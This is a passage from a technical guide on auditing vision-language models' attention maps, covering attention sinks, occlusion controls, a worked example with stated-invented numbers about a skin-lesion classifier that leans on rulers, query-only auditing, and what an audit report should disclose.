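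These checks show that the correction is safe, but they don't show whether the remaining bright region influenced the answer. To test that, the auditor covers the region in the original image, preferably with plausible background, and reruns the uncorrected model on the same question. The auditor compares the effect with that of covering random regions of the same size and shape. With 19 random regions, a bright region that matters no more than the others would still have the largest effect about one time in 20 by chance.

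### From a raw map to a finding

Suppose a clinic uses Qwen3-VL-8B to label photographs of skin lesions "suspicious" or "harmless". An auditor wants to know whether the model relies on the ruler that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor collects 200 photographs that contain a ruler and that the model called suspicious. In 170 of them, the brightest patch on the raw map is bare skin. The encoder's token norms form a single peak in every layer, so a test-time register would have few outliers to move. When the auditor asks about the background colour instead, the same patch stays brightest in 161 of the 170. Its key has a median similarity of 0.97 with the text sink's key, and the sinks contribute 11% of the length of the attention output. The patch is evidently a sink with little influence, so the auditor applies the key edit only in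 a separate pass that produces the map.

The edited model gives the same answer as the unedited model for 198 of the 200 photographs, while two runs of the unedited model agree on 199. Removing a random direction from the keys instead leaves the bare skin brightest in 168 of the 170 photographs where it was brightest before. On the cleaned map, the brightest patch lies on the ruler in 88 photographs, on the lesion in 71 and elsewhere in 41.

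The auditor then covers one region at a time with artificial skin and asks the original model again.

| Region covered | Answers changed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Ruler | 58 |
| Lesion | 64 |
| Brightest patch on the raw map | 5 |
| Random region the size of the ruler | 6 |

The raw map would have suggested that the model relies on healthy skin. The cleaned map correctly highlighted the ruler and the lesion but gave the ruler more prominence than the ablation supports.

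The model could be using the ruler to judge the lesion's size, which is medically relevant. To test this, the auditor edits the ruler's markings so that each lesion appears half as large. Only seven answers change, which suggests that the model responds more to the presence of a ruler than to the size it indicates.

The finding could read: "Removing the ruler changed 58 of 200 'suspicious' answers, compared with six for a random region of equal size. Altering the ruler's scale changed seven. We tested only photographs that contained a ruler and that the model had called suspicious." The attention map helped the auditor decide what to cover, but the finding doesn't depend on it.

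### When a corrected map misleads

If a model uses its sinks, as Gemma-4 does, cleaning the map hides a real influence. The auditor can instead read the unedited map from the layers that don't use a sliding window.

Questions about the whole scene are another exception. The encoder's high-norm tokens may contain enough information to answer "Is this indoors or outdoors?" Luo and colleagues also found that moving these tokens to the front of the image sequence, where all the other image tokens can attend to them, improved several models without any training. A cleaned map would highlight a lamp or a window and hide tokens that the language model can evidently use. For such questions, the auditor should replace the high-norm tokens with an average token and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer may depend on information the encoder gathered from many places, with no single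 region to highlight.

The auditor's own choices can also mislead. An auditor who tries six corrections and keeps the map that best outlines the object has selected the map for how plausible it looks. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the layers, cutoffs and correction using one group of images, then report results from another.

### Auditing without access to activations

Many commercial models return only text. An auditor can't detect sinks in such a model, but can still find out which parts of an image affect its answers.

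The simplest method is to divide the image into a grid, cover one cell at a time and repeat the question. A 6 by 6 grid takes 36 queries per image, compared with 576 to cover each LLaVA-1.5 patch separately. If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can measure how much the answer's probability falls. If it returns only text, the auditor should repeat each query several times, since the wording may vary by chance.

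Covering one cell at a time misses information that appears in more than one place, such as a brand name on both a shop sign and a bag. Testing every pair of cells would take 630 queries, but the auditor can limit the test to the ten most plausible cells, which gives 45 pairs. Targeted edits are often more informative. In the example above, removing the ruler, changing its scale and moving it to another photograph would have worked without an attention map.

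An open model with the same encoder is a poor substitute for the model being audited, because sink strength can differ greatly with the language model, as it did in the two InternVL models. The auditor can instead ask the developer to run the internal measurements and share both the raw and the corrected maps.

### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the analysis and to see what the correction removed. A report that relies on an attention map should include:

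- the exact model version, the full prompt and the image resolution, since the sink measurements by Zhang and colleagues depend on the prompt
- the layers and heads behind the map, and how the auditor chose them
- the norm histograms, every cutoff, and the number of tokens each cutoff selected per image
- the raw map beside the corrected one, with each scale shown and every blanked or filled patch marked
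- the correction and its settings, and whether the original or the corrected model wrote the answers
- the share of answers that stayed the same, with the result of running the original model twice
- the random controls and the ablation results, including the images on which the correction failed
- whether the evidence shows that a region changed the answer or only that it received attention
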